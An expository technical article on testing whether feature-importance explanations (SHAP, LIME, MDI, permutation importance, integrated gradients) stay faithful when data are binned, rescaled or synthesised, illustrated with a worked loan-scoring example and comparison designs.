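# Comparing Feature Importance Between Original and Transformed Data as a Test of Explanation Fidelity

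## What the check compares and what "fidelity" means in it

Feature importance scores describe how much each column of a dataset contributes to a machine-learning model's predictions. Analysts often alter a dataset before they train a model on it, for example by sorting ages into bands, swapping real records for synthetic ones or filling in missing values. To find out whether the alteration mattered, many of them compute importance scores with both the original and the transformed data and check whether the same features rank highest. A match does not by itself show that the explanations are faithful.

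Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on age, income and debt. Its lawyers want exact ages removed from the files, so the analysts replace each age with one of two bands, under 40 or 40 and over. This rule is the transformation T, and it leaves the income and debt columns unchanged. The analysts train one model on the original data and another on the transformed data, then compare the importance scores for the two models. From most to least important, the order is age, income, debt with the original data and income, age, debt with banded ages. The banding probably caused the change.

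Training a model on each version makes this a retrained comparison. (The analysts could instead have kept one model and changed only the data they fed it, a fixed-model comparison, or built a second model to reproduce the first one's predictions exactly, an equivalent-model comparison.)

People run the check for different reasons. An owner of confidential records may want to release a synthetic or anonymised copy. Researchers can wait months or years for access to sensitive data, and a copy that ranks features as the original does would let them start choosing features in the meantime. Giles, Hosseini and colleagues (2022) ran the comparison with that use in mind in *Faking feature importance*. A modeller who has binned or imputed a column wants to know whether the step changed what the model depends on. An auditor may want to know whether preprocessing hides a feature's influence. *SHAP-based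 Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit in which a lender provides preprocessed data and query access to its model, and the auditor looks at how often age or race seems to drive decisions. The lender chose the preprocessing, and if banding lowers age's rank, an auditor who never sees the original column cannot tell.

### Four importance scores

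Mean decrease in impurity, or MDI, applies to decision trees and to random forests, which average many trees. A regression tree splits its training rows into groups again and again, each time choosing the feature and cut-off that most reduce the variance of the outcome within the groups. MDI credits each reduction to the feature that made the split. Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, writes it for one tree as

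$$\mathrm{MDI}(j) = \sum_{A \text{ split on } j} p_A L_A$$

where $p_A$ is the fraction of rows that reach node $A$ and $L_A$ is the drop in variance there. A forest's MDI is the average over its trees. Scornet proved that when features are independent and their effects simply add, MDI estimates the share of the outcome's variance that each feature accounts for. When features are correlated or interact, the quantity is ill-defined.

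Permutation importance works for any model. *Permutation feature importance*, a documentation page for the Python library scikit-learn, describes the procedure: score the fitted model on a dataset, shuffle one column, score the model again, repeat the shuffle several times and average the drop in score. In the page's example, a linear model of diabetes progression has an R² of 0.356 on held-out patients, and shuffling body mass index lowers it by an average of 0.176. The result depends on the scoring metric. The patient's sex passes the example's cut-off for a reliable effect under R² but fails it under percentage error. The page also warns that permutation importance measures how important a feature is to a particular model, not the feature's intrinsic predictive value. This distinction is important when comparing two models.

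SHAP borrows from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had worked out how to divide a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the gap between one prediction and the average prediction as the winnings. Feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

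Here $N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the prediction to expect when only the features in $S$ are known. In words: reveal the applicant's features one at a time, in every possible order, note how far the expected prediction moves when feature $i$ appears, and average those moves. The values obey a sum rule:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

That is, they add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

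The formula looks worse than it is. Leave debt out, and suppose the bank's model is

score = 2 × age + income + 100

with income in thousands. There are four applicants, with an average age of 40, an average income of 50 and an average score of 230. Applicant A is 25 and earns 26, so A scores 176. Knowing only A's age, and filling in the average income, gives an expected score of 200. Knowing only the income gives 206. With two features there are two orders. If age comes first, it moves the score from 230 to 200. If it comes second, it moves the score from 206 to 176. Both moves are −30, so the SHAP value for age is −30. The same steps give −24 for income, and −30 − 24 = −54, which is 176 − 230, as the sum rule requires.

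For a linear model there is a shortcut, which Lundberg and Lee state as a corollary: multiply the feature's weight by its distance from the average, here 2 × (25 − 40) = −30. (The corollary as printed sets the starting value to the model's constant, 100 in this case. That is right only if every feature averages zero. The starting value has to be the average prediction, 230.)

That calculation replaced A's unknown income with the average over all applicants, as though age and income were unrelated. Among these four applicants, age and income rise together, and no two people are the same age. Estimating the missing income from applicants who share A's age would therefore give A's own income, and an expected score of 176 from age alone. Income alone gives the same score. Recalculating over the two orders gives −27 for age and −27 for income, so the two features now tie for A's top feature, although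 the model, the applicant and the formula haven't changed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that the theorem identifying SHAP as the only method with certain desirable properties applies once $v$ has been chosen, and doesn't determine how to choose it. In practice, analysts choose $v$ partly through the background data, the rows from which SHAP draws values for absent features. Transforming the dataset usually transforms those rows as well.

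LIME takes another route. To explain one prediction, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate many altered copies of the case, ask the model for its prediction on each, weight the copies by their closeness to the case and fit a simple linear model to the answers. Formally, the explanation is the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

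The first term measures how badly $g$ imitates the model $f$ near the case $x$, where $\pi_x$ weights points by their closeness to $x$. The second term penalises complexity. The coefficients of $g$ are the importance scores. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's explanations have the same additive form as SHAP's, but that LIME's rule-of-thumb weights do not recover the Shapley values.

### From one applicant to a ranking

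SHAP and LIME are local, meaning they score features for one case at a time. MDI and permutation importance are global and give each feature one score for a whole dataset. Most published comparisons use a global ranking, so SHAP users have to combine the scores from individual cases. They usually average the absolute SHAP values for each feature over all the cases, as the documentation for SHAP's *bar plot* describes. The sign has to be dropped because positive and negative values can cancel out. In the bank's model, the SHAP values for age are −30, −10, +10 and +30, which average to zero.

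When the ages are banded, the fixed-model version is easiest to do by hand. It keeps the formula and uses an age of 30 for everyone under 40 and 50 for everyone else. The average age is still 40.

| Applicant | Income | SHAP, income | Age | SHAP, age | Banded age | SHAP, banded age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | −24 | 25 | −30 | 30 | −20 |
| B | 38 | −12 | 35 | −10 | 30 | −20 |
| C | 62 | +12 | 45 | +10 | 50 | +20 |
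| D | 74 | +24 | 55 | +30 | 50 | +20 |
| Mean absolute value | | 18 | | 20 | | 20 |

The global scores are the same before and after the transformation, 20 for age and 18 for income, so any measure of agreement on them will return its maximum. But the most important feature has changed for every applicant in the dataset. It changed from age to income for applicants A and D, and from income to age for B and C.

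These numbers were chosen to make the contrast as stark as possible, but the mechanism is ordinary. Banding pulls extreme ages inwards and pushes middling ones outwards, and the two effects can cancel in an average of absolute values. Ribeiro and colleagues had warned more generally that a feature that matters globally may not matter in a given case, and vice versa, and a refused applicant who asks for reasons gets the local explanation.

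### Three meanings of fidelity

*Evaluating Explainability* (2025) defines explanation fidelity as how well an explanation agrees with the mechanisms the model used to reach its prediction. The ways it lists to test fidelity include deleting a feature and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Others are trying the explainer on a transparent model whose workings are known, and scrambling a model's parameters to check that the explanation changes too.

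An explanation can be faithful even if the model is bad. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right 94 percent of the time on held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. The explanation was useful because it accurately reflected this flaw in the model.

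Data fidelity, which Giles and colleagues call utility, is how well the transformed data keep the relationships in the original. They distinguish measures that compare the two distributions directly from measures that compare the results of using each dataset for a particular task, and they propose agreement in feature importance as a measure of the second kind. This is a sensible thing for a data owner to measure. However, it compares the datasets through a model of each and an explainer, and agreement can be high even when the explainer describes both models badly.

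A model can differ widely from the data behind it even when the data has not been transformed. *Faithful to What?* examines surrogates, which are simple models that imitate a neural network in a form people can read. Some imitated the network closely but failed to capture what made it predict better than simpler models. In several cases, they predicted worse than a linear model fitted to the data.

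The third meaning, used by Hwang and colleagues in their 2025 experiments, is much narrower. An explanation is faithful if the sum of its weights indicates the class the model originally predicted, and fidelity is the percentage of cases that pass this test. Suppose the bank lends to anyone who scores above the average of 230. Applicant A's SHAP values sum to −54 with the original age and −44 with the banded one, so both indicate refusal. The banded explanations for B, C and D also pass. By this standard the banded explanations have a fidelity of 100 percent, although the leading reason has changed for all four people.

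The same thing happens in real data. When Hwang and colleagues kept the model fixed and sorted age into 12 bands, age fell from first to fifth in the importance ranking for one person in a US census dataset, while the weights still pointed to the same class. Even when they searched for band edges that lowered age's rank as far as possible, fidelity in this sense never dropped below 88 percent. A high figure rules out explanations that contradict the decision, but puts very little constraint on which features they rank as important.

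The bank example also separates the first two meanings. The model is a known formula, and both columns of age values in the table are exact, given the choice of $v$, so explanation fidelity is as high as it can be before and after the banding. The local rankings still disagree because the model received different inputs. Disagreement between original and transformed data therefore does not imply that an explanation is wrong.

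Rankings can also differ even when the data is not transformed. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) compares several explainers on the same models. Explainers with similar rankings generally had similar fidelity scores. But in one task on clinical-trial data, two explainers had nearly the same fidelity scores even though the similarity between their rankings was only 0.68.

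### Four sources of agreement and disagreement

The banding may well be why the bank's two trained models have different lists. A model given only "under 40" cannot learn to distinguish a 25-year-old from a 35-year-old, and if that difference predicts repayment, age will lose importance and some correlated column may gain it. But the lists also depend on how training went, on the explainer and on the agreement measure.

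The first case is training a new model on each version of the data. Suppose the model is the smallest possible regression tree, with a single split, and is trained to predict the four applicants' original scores. Splitting at age 40 separates A and B from C and D and lowers the variance from 1,700 to 256. Splitting at an income of 50 produces the same two groups. MDI assigns the whole reduction of 1,444 to whichever column the algorithm picks, and zero to the other. Banding the ages leaves this tie in place, so an analyst who trains one tree on each version may see perfect agreement or a complete reversal, neither caused by the banding.

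Similar ties occur in larger models. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, observe that a feature may be important to one accurate model and unimportant to another, and propose reporting the range of its importance across all models that predict well. That range can be wide. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, fitted 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue, varying the penalty on large weights. The most and least penalised models differed in mean accuracy by 0.21 percentage points. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 in 73 of 100 splits of the data for the heavily penalised models, but in none for the lightly penalised ones.

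The explainer itself adds variation, because computing SHAP values exactly usually takes too much computation and most implementations estimate them by sampling. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran the same SHAP procedure twice for one refused applicant, without changing the data or the trained credit model. The top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in the second.

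The result also depends on the agreement measure. In the bank's table, comparing global scores gives perfect agreement, while comparing each applicant's top feature gives none. The 2026 paper finds a milder form of this across several datasets, where the straight-line distance between two sets of SHAP values was often small enough to suggest agreement even when the top features had changed.

A mismatch in a retrained comparison could come from any of these, or from several together. A match is no easier to interpret. An explainer that always ranked features alphabetically would give the same ranking on any two datasets with the same columns. Because mean absolute values discard the sign, two models may also both rank debt first even though one raises the score as debt grows and the other lowers it. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) includes a test for this, which changes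 the feature that two models agree is most important and checks whether both predictions move the same way. According to a catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, high or low agreement between models trained on the same data does not always reflect the quality of an explanation, because different models may learn different and equally valid rationales.

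Attributing disagreement between explanations to one source requires a control that holds the other sources constant, as in Bensmail's second experiment. It rebuilt a published workflow for finding disease markers and refitted it on 20 resamples of the patients. The workflow reports 50 genes, averaged over its fits, and the closest refit contained 23 of them. To test whether the fits disagreed only because each explained predictions for different patients, Bensmail had them all explain the same patients. They still disagreed, so the disagreement came from the models.

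## Choosing which models and data to compare

Anyone comparing original and transformed data has to decide what to hold constant, as Bensmail did with the patients. The model, the rows given to the explainer, or both can change, and the meaning of a mismatch depends on which of them changed. In the table below, $f$ is the model trained on the original data and $x$ is the case it scores.

| Design | First explanation | Second explanation | Possible sources of a mismatch |
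|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | $f$ at $x$ | a new model, trained on the transformed data, at $T(x)$ | the new model, chance in training, the changed inputs, the explainer |
| Fixed-model | $f$ at $x$ | $f$ at $T(x)$ | the changed inputs, the explainer |
| Equivalent-model | $f$ at $x$ | a model $g$ with $g(T(z)) = f(z)$ for every input $z$, at $T(x)$ | the explainer, including its settings |

The retrained comparison suits a data owner, since people who receive a synthetic or anonymised copy will train their own models on it. The fixed-model comparison suits someone who already uses a model and wants to know how its explanations change when the inputs change. The equivalent-model comparison tests the explainer. It cannot show whether the transformed data kept the original relationships, because the second model is derived algebraically, not trained on those data.

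### Separating the model from the data

A comparison that involves retraining usually explains the first model with original rows and the second with transformed rows, so both the model and the data change. Explaining each model with both versions of the data separates their effects.

The bank's four applicants show how. Code the age bands as 30 and 50, and fit a new linear model to the applicants' original scores. Least squares gives

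score = 8/3 × income − banded age + 136.67

This model reproduces all four scores exactly. Among these four people, income and age band together determine exact age, so the model recovers the lost detail from income. In doing so it changes the weight on age from 2 to −1. These are the SHAP values for applicant A's age:

| | Explained with exact ages | Explained with banded ages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on exact ages | −30 | −20 |
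| Trained on banded ages | +15 | +10 |

Moving along a row changes only the data, and moving down a column changes only the model. The usual retrained comparison changes both, moving diagonally from −30 to +10, a change of 40. If the data changes first (through the top right cell), the data accounts for 10 of that and the model for 30. If the model changes first (through the bottom left cell), the model accounts for 45 and the data for −5. Both splits are correct, because the effect of banding the input depends on which model receives it. An analyst can report both or average them, as SHAP does over feature orderings. The average here assigns 37.5 to the model and 2.5 to the data.

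Each model's global scores are the same with either version of the ages. The first model gives 20 for age and 18 for income, and the second gives 10 and 48, so on this measure the whole reversal comes from retraining.

Sometimes a cell has to stay empty. If the bank stores its bands as text labels, the first model cannot take them as input, and if someone has deleted the exact ages, nobody can fill in the left-hand column. Synthetic data pose less of a problem because both versions have the same columns, so either model can score either set of rows. But a synthetic record does not correspond to a particular real person, so the cells can hold only global scores.

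Hwang and colleagues applied the retrained design to census records of 46,144 people in Virginia to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They grouped ages into bands of equal width or bands with equal numbers of people. For each version, they trained a new model with XGBoost, a library that builds decision trees in sequence, and explained it using the same bands. As they added bands, age's average SHAP value rose, its average rank moved towards the top, and it became the leading feature for a growing share of people. They attributed this to finer bands hiding less of a person's age.

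The results for individuals were more erratic. With five or ten bands, age moved by as many as 20 places in some people's rankings. Where age had ranked first, it often dropped three to five places. A move of 20 places is possible in a dataset with eight features only because the researchers used one-hot encoding, which gives every category of a feature its own column. Rankings of these columns will look more volatile than rankings of the original features.

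They also merged the race categories, originally White, Black, Asian and Other. Keeping one category and merging the rest lowered race's average SHAP value in every case. When only White was kept separate, the average fell slightly, but the share of people for whom race ranked first fell sharply. When only Asian was kept separate, both figures fell substantially, but for the few people for whom race still ranked first, its average SHAP value was higher than with the original four categories.

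All of these comparisons change the model and the data together. They show that banding and merging, followed by retraining, can change the explanation an applicant receives, but not how much of the change comes from the new trees and how much from the new inputs. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, adds that Hwang and colleagues did not compare the shifts with the explainer's sampling noise. In Patel's smaller experiment, retraining a random forest on banded ages roughly doubled the typical shift in age's share of the SHAP values, compared with keeping the forest fixed.

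### An identity for SHAP

For one common version of SHAP, a fixed-model comparison has an exact interpretation. This version leaves features out by taking the known features from the case $x$ and the others from a background row $b$, then averaging the model's predictions over all the background rows. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this random baseline Shapley, and others call it marginal or interventional SHAP.

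Write $[x,b]_S$ for the row that takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and the rest from $b$. The value of knowing the features in $S$, for a model $h$ with background data $B$, is

$$v_h(S;\,x,B) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} h\bigl([x,b]_S\bigr)$$

Now suppose that $T$ acts on each feature separately, with one rule for age, another for income and so on. Each value in a spliced row then goes through the rule for its own column, whichever row it came from. It makes no difference whether one splices first or transforms first:

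$$T\bigl([x,b]_S\bigr) = [T(x),T(b)]_S$$

Let $g$ be any model that accepts transformed data, and let $g \circ T$ be the composed model, which transforms its input and then applies $g$. Substituting gives

$$v_{g\circ T}(S;\,x,B) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} g\bigl(T([x,b]_S)\bigr) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} g\bigl([T(x),T(b)]_S\bigr) = v_g\bigl(S;\,T(x),T(B)\bigr)$$

This holds for every set $S$. The Shapley formula uses nothing except these values, so the SHAP values must match as well:

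$$\phi_i\bigl(g;\,T(x),T(B)\bigr) = \phi_i\bigl(g\circ T;\,x,B\bigr)$$

Patel states the identity for binning a single feature. In a numerical check on 12 people, using two ways of binning, the two calculations matched exactly. The check used KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values from a sample of feature sets, and both calculations have to use the same sample. The identity holds even if $T$ is not reversible.

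In the bank's fixed-model comparison, banding changed the SHAP value for A's age from −30 to −20. By the identity, −20 is also the correct value at A's real age of 25 for a different model that rounds ages to 30 or 50 before scoring. The SHAP value rose by 10 because that model gives A a score of 186, 10 more than the original model's 176.

Binning the input of a fixed model compares two effective inputs: the original case relative to the original background, and the binned case relative to the binned background. The same interpretation applies to the fixed-model results of Hwang and colleagues. As Patel argues, a fixed-model design with binned inputs can't separate the explainer's response to a new representation from the model's response to a new input.

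The identity also simplifies retrained comparisons. If $g$ is the retrained model, explaining it with transformed rows is the same as explaining $g \circ T$ with the original rows. The diagonal of the four-cell table therefore compares two complete pipelines, $f$ and $g \circ T$, on the same people. With trees, the two cells in the bottom row can be identical. A tree trained on ages coded 30 and 50 can split only between those values, and if it splits at 40, a 25-year-old and a 30-year-old fall on the same side. Its predictions and SHAP values are then the same with or without banding.

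### Where the identity stops

The derivation fails for transformations that mix columns, such as filling in a missing income from a person's age or replacing several columns with their principal components. It also fails for one-hot encoding if the explainer treats each new column as a separate feature, because a spliced row can then have two occupations or none. Patel avoided this by placing the encoding inside the model's pipeline, so the explainers received 12 features and the forest received 106 columns.

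The identity also does not always hold for the version of SHAP that estimates missing values from applicants who share the known ones. In the bank's original model, which uses banded ages, knowing only that A is under 40 leaves two matching applicants, A and B, whose scores average 192. In the composed model, which uses exact ages, knowing A's age leaves only A, with a score of 186. The original model therefore gives −19 for age and −25 for income, while the composed model gives −22 for each.

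This version can be fragile under much smaller changes. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of ten features. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, no two patients shared a value any longer, so all ten features received identical scores. Someone who anonymises records by adding noise could see the same effect without changing the model.

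LIME has no equivalent identity. It generates altered copies of a case and fits its simple model to them on the original age scale, even when the model being explained bins age before predicting. Binning the case and the training data before running LIME is a different calculation. Patel ran both on the same people, and the coefficients differed by up to 0.016. By default, LIME also sorts every continuous feature into quartiles. An analyst who leaves this option on is comparing binned ages with binned ages, so Patel turned it off for the main comparison.

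### Building an equivalent model

Suppose now that $g$ reproduces the original model exactly once the data are transformed, so that $g \circ T = f$. The identity becomes

$$\phi_i\bigl(g;\,T(x),T(B)\bigr) = \phi_i\bigl(f;\,x,B\bigr)$$

and the two sets of SHAP values have to be identical. If the bank records age in months, for instance, the equivalent model is

score = age in months / 6 + income + 100

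Applicant A is 300 months old and the average is 480, so the SHAP value for age is (300 − 480) / 6, which is −30 as before.

Here a mismatch does count against the explainer. In the other two designs, an accurate explainer may have to give different answers, because the models or their effective inputs differ. An equivalent model removes both reasons. The two models compute the same predictions from the same people, and any difference must come from the explainer's method, its settings or its sampling error. (A match proves much less, since an alphabetical ranking would pass too.)

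The models must agree on every input, including combinations of values that don't appear in the dataset. The bank's retrained model gives all four applicants their original scores, so comparing predictions on the dataset would show no difference. But SHAP also uses predictions for rows that mix values from different applicants. For a row with A's age and D's income of 74, the original model gives 224 and the retrained one gives 304. The SHAP values differ because the models differ, not because the explainer is at fault.

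An equivalent model exists only if $f$ gives the same prediction to any two inputs that $T$ merges. The bank's original model gives different predictions for a 25-year-old and a 35-year-old, who fall in the same age band, so it has no equivalent. A tree that splits age only at 40 would have one.

A similar result holds for some global scores. In *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, Owen and Prieur (2016) use Shapley values to divide the variance of a model's output among its features, and show that reversible transformations of individual features leave the shares unchanged.

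LIME can fail an equivalent-model test when the transformation is nonlinear. If the bank replaced income with its logarithm, copies spread evenly around A on one scale would be unevenly spaced on the other, and the fitted slopes could differ. Whether that is a defect depends on what the reader wants from the explanation. LIME's coefficients are slopes on a particular scale, so a reader who takes them as facts about the model alone will be misled.

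### The constant-shift test

An early equivalent-model test examined saliency methods, which score each pixel of an image by its influence on a neural network's output. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and built a second network that cancelled the shift.

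The cancellation takes place in the first layer. Each unit there computes a weighted sum of the pixels, $w^\top x$, and adds a constant $b_1$, called the bias. If the transformation adds $m$ to the image, the second network keeps the weights and uses the bias $b_2 = b_1 - w^\top m$. Then

$$w^\top(x+m) + b_2 = w^\top x + b_1$$

Every later layer receives the same numbers as before, and the two networks give identical predictions. Both were right on 98.3 percent of the digits. The explanations did not all match:

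| Method | Explanation after the shift |
|---|---|
| Raw gradients, PatternNet, Guided Backprop | identical |
| Gradient multiplied by input | changed |
| Integrated gradients, black-image baseline | identical |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | changed |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, PatternAttribution reference | identical |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, zero reference | changed |

The bank's model shows why multiplying by the input fails. For applicant A, the original model gives a score of 2 × 25 = 50 for age and 26 for income. Suppose the bank records years since the eighteenth birthday instead of age, and adds 36 to the model's constant. The predictions stay the same, but the score for age falls to 2 × 7 = 14, so income now ranks first.

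Integrated gradients measures importance relative to a baseline input. It averages the model's gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the case and multiplies the average by the difference between them. Kindermans and colleagues set the black baseline to the darkest pixel value after the shift, so it moved with the images and the differences stayed the same. The differences did change with the all-zero baseline, because it stayed fixed while the images shifted.

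They then added a checkerboard pattern instead of a uniform shift, and the integrated gradients attributions changed with either baseline, because a baseline with one value for all pixels can't match a shift that varies from pixel to pixel. In a last experiment, they designed a shift to make the explanation of a digit show a hand-drawn cat. The cat appeared for gradient multiplied by input, for integrated gradients with either baseline and for the zero-reference method. Only the PatternAttribution reference, which depends on how the data vary and so compensates for the shift, withstood both patterns.

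The main later reply concerns the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi propose that an explanation should not depend on a feature's units or zero point, so that a temperature gets the same importance in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Their definition transforms the baseline along with the input, and integrated gradients satisfies it. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, similarly objects that the 2017 test made an unfair comparison, because it shifted the black baseline with the images but not the zero baseline. When Tan shifted the zero baseline too, the original explanation returned.

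Tan also reports that this repair failed for a cross-shaped shift, and concludes that such a shift creates an entirely new model. This seems inconsistent with the algebra. If the bias cancels the shift and the baseline moves by the same pattern, the distances and the gradients along the path stay the same, whatever the pattern. A discrepancy in the implementation seems a more likely cause of the failure.

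The objection is right about integrated gradients, but the original finding still matters in practice. Someone who shifts the data but leaves the baseline at zero will get a different explanation of the same model. The equivalent for SHAP is transforming the applicants' data but not the background data. If the bank converted applicants' ages to months but left the background ages in years, A's age would be 300 against a background average of 40, and the SHAP value for age would be about +43 instead of −30.

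A constant shift is also an easy test for raw gradients because it doesn't change slopes, but changing a feature's unit rescales its slope. In the bank's model, the slope for age is 2 in years and 1/6 in months, while the slope for income stays at 1, so the two features swap ranks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) extended the idea to families of transformations that leave a network's predictions unchanged, and derived two measures of how consistent explanations are with those symmetries.

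### Changing the model without changing the data

An analyst can also keep the data unchanged and rewrite the model. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) does this by altering a network's parameters, and treats the shift test as the input-side counterpart. The underlying requirement is that two networks that give equal outputs for all inputs should receive identical attributions, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) calls implementation invariance.

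Several explainers can give different scores for two models that compute the same function. Deep SHAP, which applies Shapley values to a network layer by layer, is one example. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the product of three features, all equal to 1, with a baseline of 0. If the model multiplies the first two features together and then multiplies the result by the third, Deep SHAP gives them scores of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it starts with the last two, the scores are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Applying the Shapley formula to the whole model gives each feature 1/3.

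Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output score backwards through its layers, can fail more severely. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes an extra layer that leaves the network's function unchanged but makes one LRP rule assign nearly all importance to parts of the image with no connection to the output. As a remedy, *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) proposes rewriting each network into a standard form before explaining it.

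For tabular data, the main case is TreeSHAP, a fast way to compute SHAP values for tree models. Its interventional variant uses background rows, as in the identity above. When a feature is absent, its path-dependent variant follows both branches of a split on that feature and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way, so the resulting SHAP values can depend on the order of the splits.

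Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, constructed two trees to show this. Both predict 2.03 when the second feature is negative. Otherwise they predict 1 if the first feature is negative and 2 if it is positive. One tree splits on the second feature first, and the other starts with the first. For cases with a prediction of 1, their parameters give these values:

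| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on the second feature first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on the first feature first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Interventional, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

The leading feature changes for 27 percent of the data, although the trees always make the same predictions. More data won't necessarily help, because *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) proves that path-dependent values can remain different from interventional ones however large the sample grows. The paper notes that the popular libraries XGBoost and LightGBM use the path-dependent variant.

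Changing units would not expose this fault. Converting a tree from years to months changes its cut-offs but not the order of its splits, so the path-dependent values stay the same. But retraining can introduce the fault unnoticed. Filom and colleagues chose their numbers so that both trees score almost equally well on the criteria that training algorithms use to pick splits. A slight change to the data could make the algorithm produce one tree instead of the other, and the comparison would then show a new leading feature for a quarter of the cases even though no prediction changed.

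## Working out what agreement the transformation should produce

An analyst should write down the expected result before running the comparison. The same result can be right after one transformation and wrong after another, and someone who sees the rankings first can interpret it favorably in either case. If age and income swap places in the ranking when the bank converts ages from years to months, something has gone wrong, but the same swap may be correct after the bank adds random noise to the ages.

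Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that every explanation method has invariances, meaning changes to the data or the model that leave its output the same, and that an invariance is a reason to reject the method only if it conflicts with the task. The prediction therefore has to be specific enough to fail, such as "After retraining a linear regression on ages in months, every SHAP value should be the same," because "Importance should be similar" rules out almost nothing.

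The analyst can make four kinds of prediction about the scores: they should match as they stand, match once they are mapped to the same features, change by an amount the analyst can estimate, or lose their pattern altogether.

### Scores that should match

Take a linear regression fitted by least squares, and a change of unit or zero point that turns feature $x_j$ into $ax_j + c$. Any prediction the model could make from the old column it can also make from the new one, by dividing the weight by $a$ and adjusting the constant. Least squares picks the predictions with the smallest squared error, and the available predictions are the same, so the refitted model makes the same choice. Its weight is $\beta_j/a$, and each value now lies $a$ times as far from the average:

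$$\phi'_j = \frac{\beta_j}{a}\cdot a\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j) = \beta_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j) = \phi_j$$

Retraining therefore produces the equivalent model, so there is no need to build it by hand. The raw weights still differ (2 per year becomes 1/6 per month), so the comparison has to use SHAP values, or weights multiplied by standard deviations. The derivation assumes that the data determine the weights uniquely. If one column is an exact copy of another, many sets of weights give the same predictions, and which set the software returns may depend on the units.

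Penalised regressions break the match. Ridge regression adds $\lambda\sum\beta_j^2$ to the squared error and lasso adds $\lambda\sum|\beta_j|$, which discourages large weights. Switching from years to months makes the weight on age 12 times smaller for the same predictions, so ridge's penalty on it falls by a factor of 144 and lasso's by a factor of 12. With the bank's four applicants and a ridge penalty of $\lambda = 100$, the global SHAP scores are:

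| | Age | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, age in years or months | 20 | 18 |
| Ridge, age in years | 9.7 | 26.9 |
| Ridge, age in months | 32.5 | 4.6 |

The top feature depends on the unit, even though both versions of the data contain the same information and the explainer has made no error. The effect is this large because age and income have a correlation of 0.99 among these applicants, so the penalty determines how the model divides credit between them. Standardising every feature before fitting, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, restores the match because both versions then give the model identical columns.

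Many other models depend on scale. In *The Impact of Feature Scaling In Machine Learning*, Pinheiro, Oliveira and colleagues (2025) tried 12 scaling methods with 14 algorithms on 16 datasets. On a dataset of dry beans, a neural network correctly classified about 30 percent of held-out beans with raw features and 93 percent with standardised ones. A support vector machine went from 58 to 93 percent. The study used default settings and measured accuracy, not importance, but there is no reason to expect a network that has barely learned the task to rank features as a good one does.

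Decision trees depend only on the order of a feature's values. To choose a split, the algorithm sorts the training rows by a feature and tries each place to cut the list in two. An increasing transformation, such as a logarithm, keeps the list in order. The algorithm then finds the same candidate groups, computes the same reductions in variance and makes the same choice, provided it breaks ties in the same way. The argument repeats inside each group, so the tree sorts the training rows into the same leaves, and MDI comes out the same. (A linear regression has no such protection against a logarithm, which changes the set of predictions it can make.)

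The tree's SHAP values also match if the cases and the background rows come from the training data. SHAP splices values from a case with values from a background row. The resulting row may be a new combination, but every value in it occurred in training and so falls on the same side of each cut-off as it did before the transformation.

Values that did not occur in training can fall on the other side of a tree's cut-off after a transformation. As Galili and Meilijson (2016) explain in *Splitting matters*, many programs place the cut-off halfway between the two nearest training values, and a nonlinear transformation moves the halfway point. If the bank's tree splits income between training values of 38 and 62, the cut-off is 50. If the bank takes logarithms first, the cut-off corresponds to an income of about 48.5, so a new applicant who earns 49 moves from below the cut-off to above it. In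 their survey of R packages, rpart and randomForest used the midpoint, while xgboost and ranger used the lower training value, which remains the cut-off under an increasing transformation.

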